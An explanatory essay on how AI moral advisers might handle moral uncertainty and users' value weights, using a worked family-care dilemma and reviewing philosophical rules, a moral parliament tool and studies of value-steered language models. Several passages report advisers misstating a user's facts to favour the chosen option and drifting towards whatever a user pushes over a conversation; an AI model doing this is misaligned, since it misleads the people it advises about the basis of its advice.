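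Judgments about cases might help. MacAskill and colleagues try this with the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. They ask whether it would be wrong to refuse to rescue a drowning child for $3,200, roughly what it cost to save a life through charity. They think it would, even if the money only removed a one-in-ten risk of drowning, but they are much less sure at one in a hundred. So they estimate that the stakes are between ten and a hundred times as high if Singer is right as if he is wrong. An adviser could ask Ana whether, if the duty theory is true, breaking her promise is worse than causing her father a month of misery. Her answer would set the rate if both theories counted that month as equally bad. But an estimate as loose as the one for Singer would not settle her case, because changing the rate from 1 to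 0.5 reverses the result.

Other proposals set the rate by formula. The philosopher Ted Lockhart's principle treats the best options on each theory as equally good and the worst as equally bad, so every theory has the same range of values. Its appeal is that theories with equal credence get an equal say. MacAskill and colleagues object that it favours theories that sort everything into two classes. Suppose an absolutist theory puts every lie in the bottom class, and the worst possible outcome on a form of utilitarianism is ten billion people living in agony. If the formula covers all possible options, a lie on the first theory becomes as bad as that agony on the second. A person with 1 per cent credence in absolutism must then refuse to lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

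They recommend equalising the theories' variance instead. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. For each theory, the system subtracts the average score from each option's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Because the absolutist theory puts all its options at the extremes, it ends up with a smaller range and less influence. They offer the method only for theories that have no real exchange rate, and they present it as a fair way to reach a decision, not as a discovery about how the theories compare.

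Either formula gives less attractive results when an adviser applies it only to the options in front of Ana. With two options, each formula gives both theories the same gap, so the credences alone decide and the care home wins. This removes the sensitivity to stakes that was the reason for using expected choiceworthiness. The result can also change if the adviser adds an option nobody would choose, such as leaving her father alone in his flat. If utilitarianism scores that option 0 and the duty theory scores it 50, the utilitarian range grows from 20 points to 60. This shrinks the difference between home and care home on that theory, and home now wins under both formulas.

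MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that their method can change its verdict when an unchosen option is added or removed. Applying the formula to every conceivable option would prevent this, but nobody could list or score them all. They tentatively accept the inconsistency as the smaller problem. The inconsistency seems serious for an AI adviser, because the adviser usually draws up the list of options.

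Expected choiceworthiness with a real exchange rate has a different weakness, which critics call fanaticism. If Ana has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in a theory that rates breaking a promise to a parent 10,000 points worse than keeping it, that theory contributes 100 points in favour of home, while utilitarianism contributes about 20 in favour of the care home. The rule therefore recommends home, even though Ana is almost certain of utilitarianism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) rejects the rule for this reason and proposes alternatives.

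### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) sketched another approach, which he called "a kind of metaphor", in which each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to one's credence in it. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) specifies the procedure. The delegates first negotiate, and may trade votes or propose compromises. They believe that a lottery will then pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group could affect the outcome of such a lottery, so the majority has a reason to bargain with it. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, and the delegates can be misled about this because they are imaginary.

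Ana's parliament has 60 utilitarian delegates and 40 from the duty theory. Utilitarianism might score her third option, the day centre with nights at home, at 55, and the duty theory might score it at 90 because it keeps the promise as she worded it. Without a deal, the lottery has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the care home and a 40 per cent chance of choosing home. That prospect is worth 52 on the utilitarian scale and 70 on the duty scale, so both groups do better by voting for the day centre. Halving the duty scores would not change this, because each group uses only its own scale.

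Expected choiceworthiness also favours the day centre here, with 69 points, or 51 after the halving. A good compromise can make the exchange rate unimportant. Newberry and Ord think a parliament reaches compromises that expected choiceworthiness rules out, and some versions of a parliament may do so. If the day centre scored only 49 and 74, it would not win on expected choiceworthiness under any credences and exchange rate. But utilitarian delegates who expect 52 from the lottery would also reject it, so Newberry and Ord's version does no better in this case.

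If the day centre has no places, the delegates have nothing to bargain over, and the care home wins by 60 votes to 40, however wrong it is to break a promise according to the duty theory. How much a decision matters under each theory can affect the result if the parliament takes several decisions together. For example, the duty delegates might give way on how Ana spends her savings in return for votes on her father's care.

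Taking decisions one at a time can also lead to inconsistent choices. If Ana gives three theories equal credence, two thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The adviser could then lead her through separate decisions to a result that every theory ranks below another she could have had. Considering all her future choices at once would avoid this, but Newberry and Ord admit that nobody could do so. They regard some inconsistency of this kind as almost unavoidable for a method that avoids fanaticism.

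The result also depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) examines the parliamentary idea using bargaining theory, which requires that outcome to be specified. But nothing in Ana's mind corresponds to a breakdown of talks, so a designer has to choose a fallback. If the fallback is the majority's first choice instead of a lottery, the utilitarian delegates can count on 60 points and have no reason to accept the day centre's 55.

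### The controls of the Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises on charitable giving, has built the Moral Parliament Tool, which anyone can use online. It divides a budget among charitable projects, 19 of them invented for the tool. The user fills a parliament with delegates for different worldviews, so someone split evenly between Kantianism and common sense might choose ten delegates for each.

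A worldview in the tool is a set of numbers, most of which run from 0 (no importance) to 1 (full importance). These cover which creatures count, whether future people count, whether preventing harm matters more than creating benefits, and how much pleasure, flourishing and justice contribute to value. Another setting covers attitudes to risk. The user can edit all of these, along with each project's chance of success and the size of its effects. The tool combines the worldview numbers with the project numbers to score each project on each worldview.

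The user then picks a rule from a list that includes the highest-credence rule, expected choiceworthiness and several kinds of voting. Under approval voting, a delegate approves every division of the budget that achieves at least 80 per cent of the best score available on her worldview, a threshold the user can change. A "moral marketplace" lets each delegate spend an equal share of the money. Nash bargaining starts from the division the marketplace produces, considers the divisions that would be better for every delegate, and chooses the one with the largest product of their gains.

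Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to these rules, warns that without a common scale, the recommendations of expected choiceworthiness may be an artefact of the numbers used. It adds that Nash bargaining has the same problem. For Nash bargaining, that seems wrong with respect to units, because doubling one worldview's scores doubles every option's product and leaves the winner unchanged.

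The choice of rule greatly affects which projects are favoured. The team gave a parliament's delegates views resembling those of effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and time, using a 2019 survey in which about two thirds of respondents called themselves utilitarians. The delegates considered nine projects. The highest-credence rule strongly favoured projects against global catastrophes. Expected choiceworthiness split the money between shrimp welfare and a project on risks from AI, while ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting, the marketplace and bargaining spread the money across several causes. Rethink Priorities concludes that users who are uncertain about morality will also be uncertain about which rule to use.

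The tool fits duty-based theories poorly, as its makers concede, because these theories may be more about what is permissible than about how much value an act produces. Its default Kantian settings give weight only to humans, include justice and equity but not pleasure or pain, and are risk-averse. None of them records a promise, so Ana could seat 40 Kantian delegates and find that her promise to her father had no effect. She also can't easily divide the decision about where he lives among worldviews, as she could a budget.

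Some users cannot say how much credence they give each theory. Rethink Priorities' funding request, *Moral parliament tool extensions for donor advising*, suggests a brief quiz to help them. The quiz would make the tool easier to use, but whoever wrote it would also decide which answers count as evidence for which worldview.

### Being unsure and having several values

All these rules treat Ana's 60 and 40 as degrees of confidence. But she may be sure that her father's well-being and her promise both matter, and have set the slider to show how much each counts. Philosophers call this view pluralism, and it involves no uncertainty about which theory is true.

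The literature does not always distinguish moral uncertainty from pluralism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* describes credence as a "degree of acceptance" and starts from the idea that each ethical perspective has strengths and weaknesses, which a pluralist could also endorse. MacAskill and colleagues say more clearly that they mean uncertainty, but they allow the "theories" in their framework to be particular moral considerations as well as complete views.

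The difference affects which rule makes sense. Someone unsure which theory is true might reasonably act on her best guess. For a pluralist, the highest-credence rule is absurd, because it ignores a promise she is certain matters. The difference also affects what Ana should do afterwards. If she chooses the care home as an uncertain utilitarian, she may have done nothing wrong, but as a pluralist she has overridden a real obligation to her father and may owe him an explanation or an effort to make up for it.

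An adviser could ask her whether, if someone convinced her tomorrow that utilitarianism was true, she would move the slider to 100 or still think that the promise counted for something. Watching her choices would not be enough, because halving the duty theory's scale has exactly the same effect on which option wins as moving her credences from 60 and 40 to 75 and 25. A system that inferred the slider from her decisions could not separate her confidence in the duty theory from how much she thought was at stake if it was true.

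## Setting weights on values

A user who is sure that several values matter can tell the adviser how much each counts. In Ana's case, the adviser might show three sliders from 0 to 10, for her promise, her father's safety and her own life. She sets them at 8, 5 and 3.

Additive scoring is the simplest way to turn such weights into advice. The system rates every option on every value, multiplies each rating by the user's weight for that value, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the weights. If wᵢ is the weight on value i and xᵢ(a) is option a's rating on that value, the score of a is

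S(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × xᵢ(a) / Σᵢ wᵢ.

This resembles the formula for expected choiceworthiness, with weights in place of credences.

The ratings below are invented and also run from 0 to 10.

| Option | Promise | Father's safety | Ana's own life | Score with sliders at 8, 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care at home | 9 | 3 | 2 | 5.81 |
| Care home | 1 | 9 | 8 | 4.81 |
| Day centre, nights at home | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.31 |

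Home scores (8×9 + 5×3 + 3×2)/16, which is 93/16, and the care home scores 77/16. The adviser recommends home.

Home's lead is not very secure. If Ana lowered the promise slider to 6, home and the care home would tie, and at 5 the care home would win. Few people could say confidently whether a promise is an 8 or a 5 to them. Ana could read the sliders as exchange rates, so that setting the promise at 8 and safety at 5 makes one more point on the promise worth 1.6 points of safety. But then she needs to know what a point of safety is, and philosophers dispute whether any such rate exists between a promise and a person's safety.

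### Where the list, the ratings and the weights come from

Designers usually supply the list of values. Savulescu and Maslen's adviser had nine values. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which compares people's moral judgments with those of language models, uses 60. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) builds a four-level hierarchy of values from dilemmas that people posted on social media, because ready-made lists may leave out many real cases. Such a list is closer to ordinary life, but Ana still doesn't help choose the values on it.

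The way a list divides up values can decide the outcome. Suppose it has separate entries for "safety from accidents" and "medical safety", and Ana sets both at 5. If each option gets the same rating on both, safety now counts twice, and the care home beats home by 5.81 to 5.14, even though her view hasn't changed. The highest-credence rule had a similar weakness.

The system normally supplies the ratings, and these contain moral judgments as well as forecasts. The day centre keeps the promise as Ana worded it. It gets only 4 for the promise because the system has assumed that her father was also asking not to spend his days among strangers. If the system had assumed that he was asking her never to abandon him, it might have given the care home a 4 for the promise. The care home would then have scored higher, by 6.31 to 5.81, without any change to Ana's sliders. An adviser that shows her the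 sliders but hides the ratings gives her less control than it seems to.

The user supplies the weights by setting them directly, filling in a questionnaire that produces them, or letting the system infer them from her behaviour. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that she might also share the software with her partner or close friends, so that it takes their values into account in choices that affect them. Ana's father, who can still say what he wants, is an obvious candidate. But if he and Ana both set weights, someone has to decide how much his count relative to hers.

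The weights may also depend on when users set them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with a language model temporarily shifts people's stated priorities towards personally focused values. If Ana talks her problem over with a chatbot before setting her sliders, she might give her own life a 5 instead of a 3. That may not be a mistake, since she may have been neglecting herself. But if the same chatbot then advises her, it will be using weights it helped to shape, so it won't simply be following her standards.

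In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) put weights on the facts of a case instead of on ethical principles. In their program, principles and facts together support arguments for different actions, and an argument is only as strong as the lowest-weighted fact it relies on. To accept one conclusion, the user has to set aside the arguments against it, and the program shows her how strong those are. If the risk that Ana's father has a bad fall has a weight of 7 and his dread of care homes a weight of 4, then choosing home means setting aside an argument of strength 7, and choosing the care home means setting aside one of 4. Ana doesn't have to say how much promises matter in general, but she does have to decide how strong a violation she will accept, and someone has to put falls and dread on the same scale.

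### Schwartz's 19 values

Several recent systems take their list of values from the psychologist Schwartz, whose ten values appeared in some of Chakraborty and colleagues' prompts. His theory of basic human values describes what motivates people across cultures, and its refined version has 19 values in four groups.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-directed thoughts, self-directed actions, stimulation, hedonism |
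| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance, resources, face |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, rule conformity, interpersonal conformity, humility |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, universal concern, preservation of nature, tolerance |

"Resources" means control of material and social resources, and "face" means protecting one's public image. Hedonism, face and humility each lie on a border between two groups.

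Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values reflect similar motives, so someone who cares about tolerance probably cares about universal concern as well. Values on opposite sides, such as achievement and caring, tend to conflict. Unlike a plain list, the circle helps a designer predict which values a user will have to trade against each other.

Psychologists measure a person's priorities with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 57 short descriptions of people. The respondent rates how similar each person is to her on a scale from 1 to 6. Researchers average her ratings for each value and compare them with her overall average, because some people rate everything highly. A high score therefore means that a value matters more to her than her other values do.

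In these terms, Ana's promise belongs mostly under dependability, which the theory defines as being responsible and loyal to others. Her father's safety belongs under caring rather than personal security, which concerns safety in one's own surroundings. Her own life belongs partly under self-directed actions, the freedom to decide what one does. Caring and dependability are in the same group, so the theory would predict little conflict between them. But they support different options for Ana, and that conflict is the hardest part of her decision.

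The theory also doesn't claim that anyone ought to have these values. It counts dominance and wealth as values because people pursue them. A son might care a great deal about money and still believe that it should have no influence on where his father lives. The questionnaire would record only that he cares about money, so a moral adviser that used his profile as its standard would give money a weight he rejects. Sliders could avoid this if users set them to show how much each value should count in the decision, rather than how much they care about it.

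### Ranking posts by a user's weights

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested whether people can recognise their own weights in how a system ranks posts on X, formerly Twitter. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of the 19 values. The system multiplied each rating by the user's weight for that value and ranked the posts by their totals. Weights ran from −1 to 1, so users could lower the ranking of posts that expressed a value as well as raise it. For example, a post rated 6 for caring would gain 6 points if the user gave caring a weight of 1 and lose 6 if the weight was −1.

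The researchers checked the ratings against 4,562 posts that at least four people each had rated. The model's ratings were on average 0.95 points from the human consensus, compared with 1.07 for an individual human rater. The model therefore did about as well as a person, though both were off by about a point on a scale of only six steps. An error of one point could erase home's lead in Ana's table, which is exactly one point on a ten-step scale.

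In the first experiment, 141 people filled in the values questionnaire, and the system picked out values they had scored highly. Each person then saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one ranked by just one of those values and one in the platform's usual order, and had to say which contained more content reflecting the value. They were right in 76.1 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy varied a lot between values. People recognised a feed ranked by caring 89.7 per cent of the time, but did no better than chance with interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting or harming others. Only 17 people saw the conformity feed, so that result is uncertain.

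In the second experiment, 250 participants set sliders themselves and watched their feeds change. Depending on their group, they could move up to five sliders or all 19. Those who changed one slider later picked out their own feed in 72.6 per cent of trials, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who changed more than one. Beyond that drop, changing more sliders made no clear difference. The comparison between one slider and several was not part of the planned analysis, so it deserves some caution.

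These percentages overstate how often people recognised the feed, because people who see no difference still guess right half the time. If everyone either recognised the feed or guessed, people recognised it in about 45 per cent of trials after changing one slider and in about 23 per cent after changing several. So people who had set several weights minutes earlier usually could not see their effect. The formula applies the weights exactly, but a user who can't see what her weights do has no good way to notice that she has set them wrongly.

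People's slider settings only partly matched their questionnaire scores. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the mean correlation between the two was 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlation was positive for 93.6 per cent of them, so the settings were far from random. Some of the gap may be reasonable, because a person can value tradition and not want to read about it. Some may come from mood, or from not understanding what "self-directed thoughts" means. An adviser that used Ana's questionnaire could easily recommend something different from one that used her sliders.

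Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' system ranked posts rather than giving moral advice, so their results may not fully carry over. A post expresses a value in its words and pictures, so a reader can judge the rating for herself. A rating of how safe Ana's father would be at home is a forecast, and she may have to wait months to find out whether it was right. Participants could also use the 20 posts in each feed to work out what the ranking favoured, while the one recommendation Ana gets would tell her much less.

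### Giving a weight to a language model

A chatbot that gives advice in prose can take the user's weights into account as it writes, without computing a score. Developers have three main ways to make it do this.

The easiest way to set weights is to put them in the prompt. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* gives a model a profile of 60 values, each with an importance from 0 to 1, and tells it to judge a dilemma entirely by that profile. This works with any model and takes seconds. However, the model doesn't have to multiply or add the numbers. It processes "0.8" like any other text and may treat 0.8 and 0.6 alike.

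Activation steering changes what happens inside the model as it writes. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, its activations. To steer a model towards dependability, researchers collect pairs of answers in which one expresses dependability and the other doesn't. They run both through the model, record the activations and work out the typical difference between them. That difference is a direction in the space of activations, called a steering vector. When the model later writes advice, the software adds the vector to its activations at chosen layers. *VISPA* (2026) writes this as

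ĥ = h + λᵥ × v,

where h is the original activation, v is the vector for the value and λᵥ is the strength of the push. Since each value can have its own strength, a slider could in principle set λᵥ directly.

In practice, the strength of the push is a poor substitute for a weight. There is no reason to expect doubling it to make a value count twice as much, and pushing too hard damages the writing.

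Steering a model towards one value also affects others. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, extracted vectors for 20 values, Schwartz's 19 and one addition, and compared the angles between the vectors with the values' positions on Schwartz's circle. For the best method, the rank correlation with the theory was 0.51 in a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and 0.33 in the version trained to follow instructions. Steering towards one value strengthened compatible values and weakened opposing ones, as the theory predicts, and methods whose vectors fitted the circle better had more of these side effects.

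Abootorabi and colleagues regard this as a good sign, since it suggests that the vectors capture what the values mean. But it is a problem for a user who wants to trade one value against a neighbouring one. If Ana turned up dependability, the model would probably also stress caring more, which is the value she wants to weigh it against. Additive scoring doesn't have this side effect, because each slider changes one number.

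The third way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further. To avoid training a new model for every user, developers can train a small adapter for each value. An adapter adds parameters that change how the model answers, and the original parameters stay as they are. The training again uses pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to write the one that expresses the value. When a user asks for advice, the system loads the adapters for her values and adds their effects. Both fine-tuning and activation steering require access to the inside of the model, so someone who only rents a commercial chatbot cannot use them.

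### Advice for 152 value profiles

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compared all three on questions much like Ana's. They had language models write 1,501 short first-person dilemmas, each with two values in conflict and ending in a request for advice. They also used model-based checks to remove dilemmas in which one side was clearly more defensible. To represent users, they chose 152 questionnaire profiles, as different from one another as possible, from a sample of 959 Americans.

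Their dilemmas always set values from two different groups of the circle against each other, such as achievement against caring. These are the conflicts that Schwartz's theory predicts. The test leaves out the sort that troubles Ana most, in which both values belong to the same group. For example, a promise and a parent's safety both fall under self-transcendence.

For each question, the system selects two of the user's values in three steps:

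1. A language model rates how relevant each of the 19 values is to the question, as 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The system multiplies each relevance rating by the user's score for that value.
3. It takes the two values with the highest results as its targets.

The prompt then describes the user as strongly valuing those two things. It also lists up to two relevant values that are below the user's own average, with an instruction to give them lower priority.

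To measure success, another model rated how strongly each answer expressed each relevant value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh calculated the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's profile. The correlation is 1 if the answer stresses the relevant values in the user's order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed. A separate model scored the logic of each answer from 1 to 5. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024.

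| What the model received | Rank correlation | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and fine-tuning | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Giving the model part of a user's profile worked better than giving it the full profile. This seems to be partly because the model was told to play down the values the user was willing to give up, as well as what she cared about most. In a smaller test without the instruction to play down values, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the level of the full profile.

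Telling the model the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics had almost no effect, with a correlation of 0.133. The prompting results also held on a larger commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where the correlation rose from 0.064 with no information to 0.354 with selected values. On Qwen3-8B, another small model, the correlation was 0.541 with selected values in the prompt, and fine-tuning added 0.05. A model that follows instructions well may get most of the benefit from the prompt alone.

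Even the best figure is only about halfway to a perfect match. The method also discards much of the information in a weight. Once the system has picked two values, it describes both as strongly valued, and activation steering is equally strong for each. A user who values dependability far more than caring can therefore get the same instructions as one who values it slightly more. In Ana's table, lowering the promise from 8 to 5 changes the recommendation, but here a change of that size has no effect unless it changes which values the system selects.

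Comparing each value with the user's own average can also produce odd results. If Ana's three sliders were her whole profile, the average would be 5.33, so her father's safety, at 5, would get a slightly negative score. The system could then play down his safety, although she had put it in the middle of the scale. With 19 values, this would happen less often to something a user cared about, but it still could if they cared about nearly everything.

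In one dilemma, a woman has won a fully paid six-month residency to make a series about street vendors. She also organises medicine deliveries for three older neighbours and feeds her sister's newborn twins in the late evening. Her profile puts achievement, self-direction and resources first. Without the profile, the model advised staying. With the selected values, it advised taking the residency, as it did under every other method that used her values.

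However, the answer based on selected values gave the questionable reason that arrangements seemed to be in place for the neighbours. The user had written that others could step in, but that it would be a scramble and could cause small, real harms. The model had been told to give some values less priority, and it described the facts in a way that favoured the option it chose. Additive scoring keeps the weights separate from the facts, since a low weight on caring doesn't change the rating of harm to the neighbours. A user who sees an accurate rating of the harm can still change her mind about the weight.

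### Whose values the advice reflected less well

The advice matched users least well when their highest value belonged to self-enhancement. With selected values and fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.41 for people who put dominance first and 0.61 for people who put preservation of nature first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe self-enhancement as the hardest group of values to steer, and they suspect that the model's tendency to be cautious and helpful makes such values harder to express.

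The paper's figures suggest something slightly different. Without any information about the user, the correlations were −0.04 for dominance and 0.24 for nature, so the dominance group gained 0.45 and the nature group 0.37. The model moved at least as far for people who valued power, but it started further away from them. Either way, those users get less faithful advice. Some readers may welcome that in a moral adviser, but a developer who wants such a limit should set it openly and tell users.

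Because the evaluation relied heavily on language models as judges, the researchers also asked 51 people to rate how strongly each of several values came through in the advice, on a scale from 1 to 6. The two selected values averaged 4.44 in ordinary answers and 4.62 when the prompt included those values, a gain of 0.19 before rounding. Ratings of the other values hardly changed.

That is a very small difference for a person to notice. It is compatible with the larger rise in the rank correlation, because slight changes in emphasis can reorder values that are close together. Participants also judged only the prompting method, and fine-tuning might have produced a more noticeable gain. Still, the ordinary answers scored 4.44 for values the model had no information about. Advice on a dilemma about caring and achievement will discuss both, whoever asks. A user like Ana could therefore struggle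 to tell advice tailored to her weights from advice written for nobody in particular.

### Weights in a long conversation

All of these tests looked at single answers, but people who ask about a parent's care usually continue the conversation. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, ran ten-turn conversations in which one model gave advice and another played the user. They steered the adviser towards one of two opposed values, such as self-direction and security, and had the simulated user argue for either the same value or the opposing one. After every turn, they estimated from the adviser's activations which value it leaned towards.

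Overall, the models favoured self-direction over security even without steering. When the adviser and user favoured opposite values, the one whose value matched this lean usually prevailed. Steering that seemed to work in the first few turns often faded or reversed. Activation steering held up better than a prompt but could make the conversation less coherent.

Reminders reduced drift in some models. In one version, a separate model inserted a fresh instruction whenever the adviser strayed from its target. In one test, the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, was meant to favour security while the user argued for self-direction. Between the first and last turns, it moved 1.35 points towards self-direction on a standardised scale under an ordinary prompt, compared with 0.30 with reminders. In the study's other conflict, between universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and power, reminders also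 reduced drift in both Llama models but made almost no difference in Qwen3-14B.

The simulated users had instructions to push for a value, and a real person may be less persistent. But Ana might push without meaning to. Suppose she gives security a high weight on a calm afternoon, then spends an evening telling the adviser how trapped she feels. The model already tends to favour self-direction, and everything she says adds to that tendency. By the tenth message, the advice may reflect what she said that evening more than the weights she set. She might prefer that, if the evening taught her something about what she can bear. The adviser could ask whether she wants to change the weights, so that she would at least know the standard for its advice had changed.

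## What value weights assume about comparing values

With Ana's sliders at 8 for her promise, 5 for her father's safety and 3 for her own life, additive scoring recommended care at home. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the result represents Ana's view only if promises, safety and free time fit on one scale, the promise counts the same way in every situation, and a high rating on one value can make up for a low rating on another. Ana also has to know how much a point on each slider is worth when she sets it.

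### One scale for promises and safety

Philosophers who doubt that such a scale exists use the word "incommensurable" in different ways. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, calls two things incommensurable if no unit measures the value of both, and incomparable if no comparison between them holds. Incommensurable things can still be comparable. A donation to Oxfam could be morally better than a new car even if no unit measures the value of both. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used "incommensurable" for a stronger claim, that neither option is better and the two are not equally good.

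The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Raz's best-known example, a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Chang named this the small-improvement argument.

Ana's case fits the pattern if she lowers the promise slider to 6, where care at home and the care home tie. Suppose the care home then offers her father a room nearer the nurses, which raises its safety rating from 9 to 9.1 and makes it win by 0.04 points. If Ana feels exactly as torn as before, no exact weights can reproduce her view, because additive scoring gives every option a number and any improvement, however small, breaks a tie.

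Philosophers disagree about what her hesitation would mean. Perhaps she doesn't know enough, and one option is in fact better. John Broome and others attribute such cases to vagueness. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, it may be neither true nor false that the care home is better. Raz thinks no comparison holds. Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal.

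Chang's argument against Raz's view uses Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their arts are too different for them to be equally creative. But Mozart was plainly more creative than a bad sculptor, and we can imagine a series of slightly better sculptors leading from the bad one to Michelangelo. Chang thinks one small improvement cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Ana could build a similar series from a neglectful care home, which is plainly worse than care at home, to the good one she has visited. The argument is suggestive, but it resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, which implies that a single grain is a heap.

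An adviser doesn't have to settle this dispute, but which side is right affects what it should tell Ana. If she lacks knowledge, she should find out more, perhaps by arranging a trial week. If the options are on a par, more facts may not help, and she can reasonably choose either. In both cases, a recommendation based on a lead of 0.04 is more precise than her own judgment.

Decision analysts, who help organisations with several goals choose between options, can reply that their weights make no claim about what values have in common. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much a person must gain on one objective to compensate for achieving less on another. The textbook Keeney wrote with Howard Raiffa is even described as helping with trade-offs "between incommensurable objectives". On this reading, Ana's 8 and 5 represent only how much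 safety she would give up to keep her promise more fully. Similarly, someone can pay the same for a violin lesson as for a filling without thinking that the two provide the same kind of value.

I think this reply works against the charge about a shared substance.

It still requires Ana to have a rate of exchange, and to keep it the same however low her father's safety falls. Raz describes a case in which people refuse to have such a rate. Someone offered a large sum to leave her husband for a month will typically be indignant. Raz thinks that refusing to put a price on companionship is part of being capable of it. He doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who put money first would be acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

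Elizabeth Anderson's example is closer to Ana's situation. Anderson argues that if someone could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship, they would ordinarily ask what they owe to a mother and to a friend, not which of them has more value overall. Chang replies that Anderson wrongly assumes that goods are comparable only if they have some value in common. Ana has to decide where her father will live, but it doesn't follow that she must do so by giving her promise a weight.

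Ana may also be able to compare some cases without having a general rate. Chang notes that even if two values are incomparable in the abstract, a notable instance of one is plausibly comparable with a trivial instance of the other. Ana can be sure that one night's respite in a care home is less bad than a broken hip. A few judgments like that limit what her weights could be but don't determine them exactly.

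Her sense that nothing could make up for a broken promise is weaker evidence against value weights than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher James Griffin, points out that a loss can feel irreplaceable even when the options are easy to compare. For example, someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate.

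### A promise that counts only sometimes

Suppose Ana thinks her promise to her father counts in favour of an option only while he still wants her to keep it. If he later wanted to move into a care home, holding him to the promise would count against an option, because she would be using her promise to him to overrule him.

No weight fits this view. Take two options with the same ratings for safety and for Ana's own life, but with 9 and 1 for the promise. Let w be the weight on the promise and W the sum of all the weights, which is positive. The two scores differ by

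(9w − 1w) / W = 8w / W.

Ana prefers the option with the 9 while her father wants her to keep the promise, so w must be positive. Once he wants to move, she prefers the option with the 1, so w must be negative, but no number is both positive and negative. If she thinks instead that the promise lapses, w must be zero in the second situation, which also contradicts the positive w in the first.

Decision analysts call the missing condition preferential independence. It requires that Ana's preference between more and less of one thing not depend on the rest of the situation. Some dependence is harmless. For example, her exhaustion may make a fall more likely, but the system can include that in the safety rating. The problem arises when circumstances change whether a rating counts for or against an option, as in Dancy's example of the borrowed book. This is a bigger problem for weights than for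 theories, because a theory can state when that change occurs.

A designer could deal with one condition by renaming the slider "keeping promises that the other person still cares about" and adding another for what Ana's father wants now. But Ana may also think it matters whether he was clear-headed when he changed his mind, or was only trying to spare her. The designer can keep adding sliders, or leave these questions to the system's ratings, where Ana won't see the answers. Separate weights for separate situations would also work, but someone would have to write the rule for deciding which situation Ana is in, and that rule would contain most of the moral judgment.

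### Why the day centre never wins

The day centre came last with Ana's sliders at 8, 5 and 3, and no other setting would make it win. The easiest way to see why is to average the ratings of the other two options.

| | Promise | Father's safety | Ana's own life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care at home | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Care home | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Average of these two | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Day centre, nights at home | 4 | 5 | 4 |

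On every value, the average rating of care at home and the care home is one point higher than the day centre's rating. Each option's score is a weighted average of its ratings, so the average of those two options' scores is also one point above the day centre's score, whatever the weights. With Ana's weights, for example, the two scores are 5.81 and 4.81, which average 5.31, and the day centre scores 4.31. At least one of the two options must score as high as their average, so at least one beats the day centre by a point or more.

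Yet the day centre is a reasonable choice. Care at home scores only 2 for Ana's own life and 3 for her father's safety, and the care home scores only 1 for the promise. A user who wants every value to score at least 4 would choose the day centre, because it is the only option that meets this condition. No slider setting would give Ana that recommendation, and the screen would not show her why.

The row of averages describes a coin toss between the two extremes, which she could choose. But the toss would leave her with one extreme or the other, and she likes the day centre because it avoids both.

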